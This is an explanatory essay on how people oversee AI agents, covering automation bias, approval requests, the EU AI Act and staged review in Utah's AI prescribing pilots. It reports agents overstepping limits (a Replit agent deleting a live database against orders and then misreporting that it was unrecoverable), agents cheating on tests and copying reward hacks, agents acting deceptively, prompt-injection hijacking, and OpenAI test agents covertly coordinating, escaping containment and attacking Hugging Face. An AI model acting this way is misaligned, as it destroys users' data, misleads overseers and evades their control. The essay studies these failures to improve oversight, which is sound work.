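An agent can also be reliable in one respect and unreliable in another. Gray Swan tests whether attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as a web page. According to Eastmoney, an attacker who tried 15 different attacks had a 94.3% chance of hijacking Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL but only a 2.3% chance of hijacking Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks, but they cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

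These figures are not accident rates. The test has only 25 scenarios, a cheat may do no lasting harm, and a user's own tasks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, so it has a commercial relationship with some of the companies it ranks.

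Even the lowest cheating rate could encourage complacency. Suppose a user gives an agent 20 tasks a day and it cheats on 0.8% of them. On average it will cheat about once every six working days, but she may not notice, so a whole month could easily look perfect to her.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit and publishing his impressions. At first he was enthusiastic and called it addictive. He kept using it even after he found that it had hidden bugs and made up data. Later, after he had told it to make no more changes without permission, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives.

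The agent also wrongly reported that the database could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones and offer a mode that let the agent plan but not act.

Lemkin's case fits the prediction for coding agents, because he knew of specific failures and still left the agent able to destroy something valuable. But most of the evidence comes from his own posts, and he was running an experiment he expected to write about, so he may have taken more risks than an ordinary user. One accident is also too little evidence to estimate how often such accidents happen.

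The agent could disobey the user's instruction not to change anything because it still had permission to alter the live database. Removing that permission would have protected the data even if he had trusted the agent completely.

### Whether a lack of dread makes people careless

Usage records support part of the argument about office agents. Programmers approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests, and most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous one.

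Surveys, however, suggest that people are uneasy with these agents. Few of Conjointly's Australian respondents would let an agent buy something unchecked, and the students who tried OpenClaw wanted to see emails before the agent sent them. People appear more cautious when a researcher asks them about an agent than after they have worked with one for hours.

Low dread may not explain complacency, since drivers using Tesla's Autopilot looked away from the road even though a crash could have killed them. The experiments on complacency point to attention and competing work, which affect people whether or not the task is frightening.

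Dread may therefore influence whether people accept a machine in a domain but have much less effect on how closely they watch it afterwards. If so, office agents are dangerous mainly because the public feared them so little that companies could release them without first proving they were safe. Researchers could test this by giving people the same agent, with the same errors, and varying only how much harm they believe an error would do. If dread makes people watch more closely, those who think a mistake could harm a patient should catch more errors than those who think it would spoil a holiday.

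### Giving users better information

If people trust agents too much because they don't know how often they fail, publishing failure rates should help. The tracker could help a company decide which model to buy. It helps less after the purchase, because people rarely look up statistics before approving an action, and many users of personal agents don't know which model their agent runs on.

There is some evidence that information changes behaviour. In the dashboard experiment, people checked more after learning about the system's errors. But Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and Americans did not become more confident in self-driving cars as more of them learned what full automation meant.

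Specific information is likely to work better than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. A message that an agent got 6 of its last 200 refunds wrong shows the user which work to check. But it could also discourage the user from relying on a good agent, as the forecasting model's errors did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Showing the user's own error rate beside the agent's would reduce this risk, because the decision to delegate depends on the difference between the two rates.

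### Asking people to approve everything

Requiring approval for every action is a safeguard that depends on reviewers noticing what is wrong. Some of the clearest evidence on whether they do comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

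All of them were trained to read the scans and could check the suggestion as they would a second opinion. The experiment did not measure how well they would have done without any suggestion, so it doesn't show exactly how much the bad advice worsened their performance. They were also not treating the patients, and might have looked more carefully if they had been.

A human reviewer can make decisions worse by overruling a more accurate machine and introducing more errors than they correct. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while people and AI tended to do better together when creating something.

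In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green argues that governments have relied on human review without evidence that it works. Green examined 41 policies. Some banned fully automated decisions, others preserved officials' discretion to overrule an algorithm, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that people cannot do what these policies ask. Worse, in Green's view, a reviewer's presence can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and let its supplier and the agency shift blame to frontline staff.

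Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the proposal. These requirements are harder to apply to a freelancer who installs a coding agent at home. Human review also has uses beyond catching errors, such as hearing an appeal. But a company could meet Green's main demand, evidence that oversight works, with little effort by inserting known errors into the work its reviewers see and counting how many they find.

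### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since instructions helped little in earlier experiments. The article calls for oversight in proportion to the risk but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a company could give a tired employee a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias, and then argue that it had complied.

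Companies don't have to comply with these duties yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. It is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, which include many medical devices.

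The Act's categories leave out many agents that people are likely to check too little. An ordinary coding or email agent is not high-risk unless somebody uses it for a listed purpose. Medical software often counts as high-risk. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle rules, and the Act excludes military systems. Lemkin's agent would probably have fallen outside Article 14, even though an effective overseer should be able to stop the kind of mistake it made.

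### Reviewing the riskiest actions closely

Instead of glancing at everything, reviewers could spend their time on the actions that would do the most damage. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a reviewer has 100 minutes. All the numbers in this table are illustrative:

| | Light review of all 1,000 | Close review of the riskiest 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per action | 6 seconds | 1 minute |
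| Total time | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Harmful actions the reviewer sees | 10 | 8 |
| Share of those she catches | 15% | 70% |
| Harmful actions caught | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Harmful actions missed | 8.5 | 4.4 |

The 15% is close to the share of testers who refused the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. The 70% is a guess about what a minute of attention can achieve.

Close review catches more in this example because the sorting is good: 8 of the 10 harmful actions are among the riskiest 100. It would still catch more as long as at least three of them were in that group. If the sorting were no better than chance, the reviewer would on average see only one harmful action and catch 0.7, fewer than with light review. An attacker could make the sorting fail by making a harmful action look routine. The reviewer should therefore keep some of her time for actions chosen at random.

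The most natural way to sort actions is by whether they can be undone. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's study appeared to be irreversible, so a reviewer could spend much more than a minute on each of those. But a series of steps that look harmless can also end badly. For example, an agent might copy customer records into a folder and later share that folder with a supplier. A reviewer who saw only one of these steps might approve it.

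Companies can also make more actions reversible. An email program can hold a message for ten minutes, a shop can accept cancellations for an hour, and a database can keep deleted records for a month. These measures still work when the user has stopped paying attention. They do little about a leaked secret, which nobody can take back.

### Using AI to watch the rest

Another AI could check the 900 actions that the reviewer in the example never sees. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the research organisation METR, describes 25 cases in which agents went beyond what their users wanted and also acted deceptively. In 5 of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case, because none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

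That conclusion applies only to incidents that somebody found, and a case in which an agent concealed what it did would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests. It repeatedly refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and compared it with cases that people had identified. It still treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

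Catching one agent's cheating may not stop other agents from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

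A company that runs teams of agents should therefore block a rejected cheat and also remove it from the agents' shared records. Vaid's agents worked on tasks with an automated check that they could cheat, so cheating may spread more slowly in work without such a check.

### Loosening review in stages

Regulators can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. Patients answer questions about their medical history and scan their faces with a phone. The AI handles only mild to moderate cases and refers the rest to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

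ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
3. After that, a doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI refers to a human.

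To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for physical harm.

A perfect record on 100 patients would prove less than it might seem to. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

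*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n*

If the AI makes no mistakes with the 100 patients in the first stage, the bound on its error rate is about 3%, so it could still be making mistakes with 3 patients in 100. After 500 patients without a mistake, the bound is about 0.6%.

The calculation assumes that doctors notice every error. If they noticed only half, the bound after 500 patients would double to about 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that Nolla does not change the AI, since an update could change its error rate.

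Nolla can continue without a perfect record. With 95% agreement, doctors could disagree with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions. The upper bound on the rate of disagreement would be about 10%. Some disagreements would be matters of judgment, since two good dermatologists may choose different creams.

Rare harms are the hardest to detect. If the AI seriously harmed 1 patient in 1,000, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing no serious harm in 500 patients. That many cases may be enough here because acne creams seldom cause serious harm, but it would not be enough for a drug that can stop the heart.

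The final stage could also miss small problems. If 5 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong, a random 10% sample would have only about a 41% chance of including any of them. Reviewing every reported side effect should help, if patients report them.

Utah applies different standards to other AI systems. For a pilot by the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Legion's AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs of suicidality or mania, so a mistake could be far more serious than choosing the wrong acne cream.

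An older pilot in the state uses Doctronic's AI to renew existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that clinicians agreed with most of the AI's recommendations over five months. That may mean the AI was accurate, but reviewers who see a recommendation first may also be inclined to accept it, as the radiologists were. Doctors could reduce this problem by deciding on the treatment before they see the AI's choice.

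An earlier update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Clinicians still had to authorise every request then, so this result reflects the combined performance of the AI and its reviewers. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, although the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

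### Outside testing and incident reports

Independent testers can compare many products, whereas Utah's clinicians judge one at a time. Testers can also look for failures that a company might prefer not to publish, and investigate after something goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR then sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

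METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their actions seemed aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing the answers. OpenAI's engineers had relied on a barrier between the agents, but it failed. This was a containment failure in a test, so it provides little evidence about how office users supervise their agents.

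The investigation depended on OpenAI's cooperation. METR had at first planned a two-day visit, and it received a fuller set of records only after reporting that the earlier ones were incomplete. The agreed scope also excluded earlier incidents during training. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to understand what had happened and prevent similar incidents. If the law required companies to admit investigators, such inquiries would depend less on a company's goodwill.

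Users' reports can reveal problems that testers don't think of. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 of them from public posts. About 17% describe destructive actions, and 121 (3.4%) describe irreversible or critical harm. An AI sorted the reports and nobody verified them, so some may be mistaken or exaggerated.

The 3.4% is a share of complaints, so it can't be used to work out how often agents cause severe harm. People rarely post about successful tasks and may never notice some failures. Analysts can calculate crash rates for robotaxis because they know how far the cars have driven as well as how often they crash. To calculate a similar rate for agents, they would need companies to report the number of tasks, and preferably the number of irreversible actions, along with the incidents.

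Testing and reporting also cannot stop a harmful action in progress. But a company can use them to decide which model to avoid or which permissions to remove, so that less depends on an inattentive user.

### Reluctance as a brake

Some resistance to automation may be worth keeping. If people refuse to use a machine until they see evidence, companies have a reason to produce it, and regulators gain time to find faults while few people are exposed. Fear can also protect people when nobody yet knows how likely a disaster is, as the arguments about dread suggested.

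Professionals can also slow deployment. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a prescription renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and new drug interactions. The board also objected that the state had gone ahead with the pilot without consulting it. According to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, the board asked for the pilot to be suspended.

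In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce thanked the board for its expertise but did not suspend the pilot, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. That safeguard was already in place, so the board's letter did not cause it, although the state may have included it because it expected doctors to object. Doctors also have an interest in keeping work that the law reserves for them, but that doesn't make their clinical concerns wrong.

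Caution can also harm people. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* notes that patients can struggle to renew prescriptions because of cost and a shortage of providers. A patient who runs out of blood pressure medicine while the state gathers evidence may be worse off than one whose AI makes an occasional mistake. Keeping safe robotaxis off the road can likewise lead to avoidable deaths.

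The main weakness of public reluctance is that it may slow the wrong systems. Two doctors had to approve each of Nolla's first 100 prescriptions for acne cream. Meanwhile, most Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests, either entirely or for a whole class of commands, and some of them were presumably working on systems that thousands of people depend on. This difference suggests that people respond more to how frightening a mistake sounds than to how much damage it could do and whether anyone could repair it.

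This does not mean that people should worry less about medicine or weapons, because making them more comfortable with a robotaxi would not make anyone check a coding agent more carefully. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Sunil quotes, is not necessarily against AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Employers could apply the same principle to office agents. Few would give a new bookkeeper full control of the company's bank account on the first day, however friendly and competent the bookkeeper seemed.
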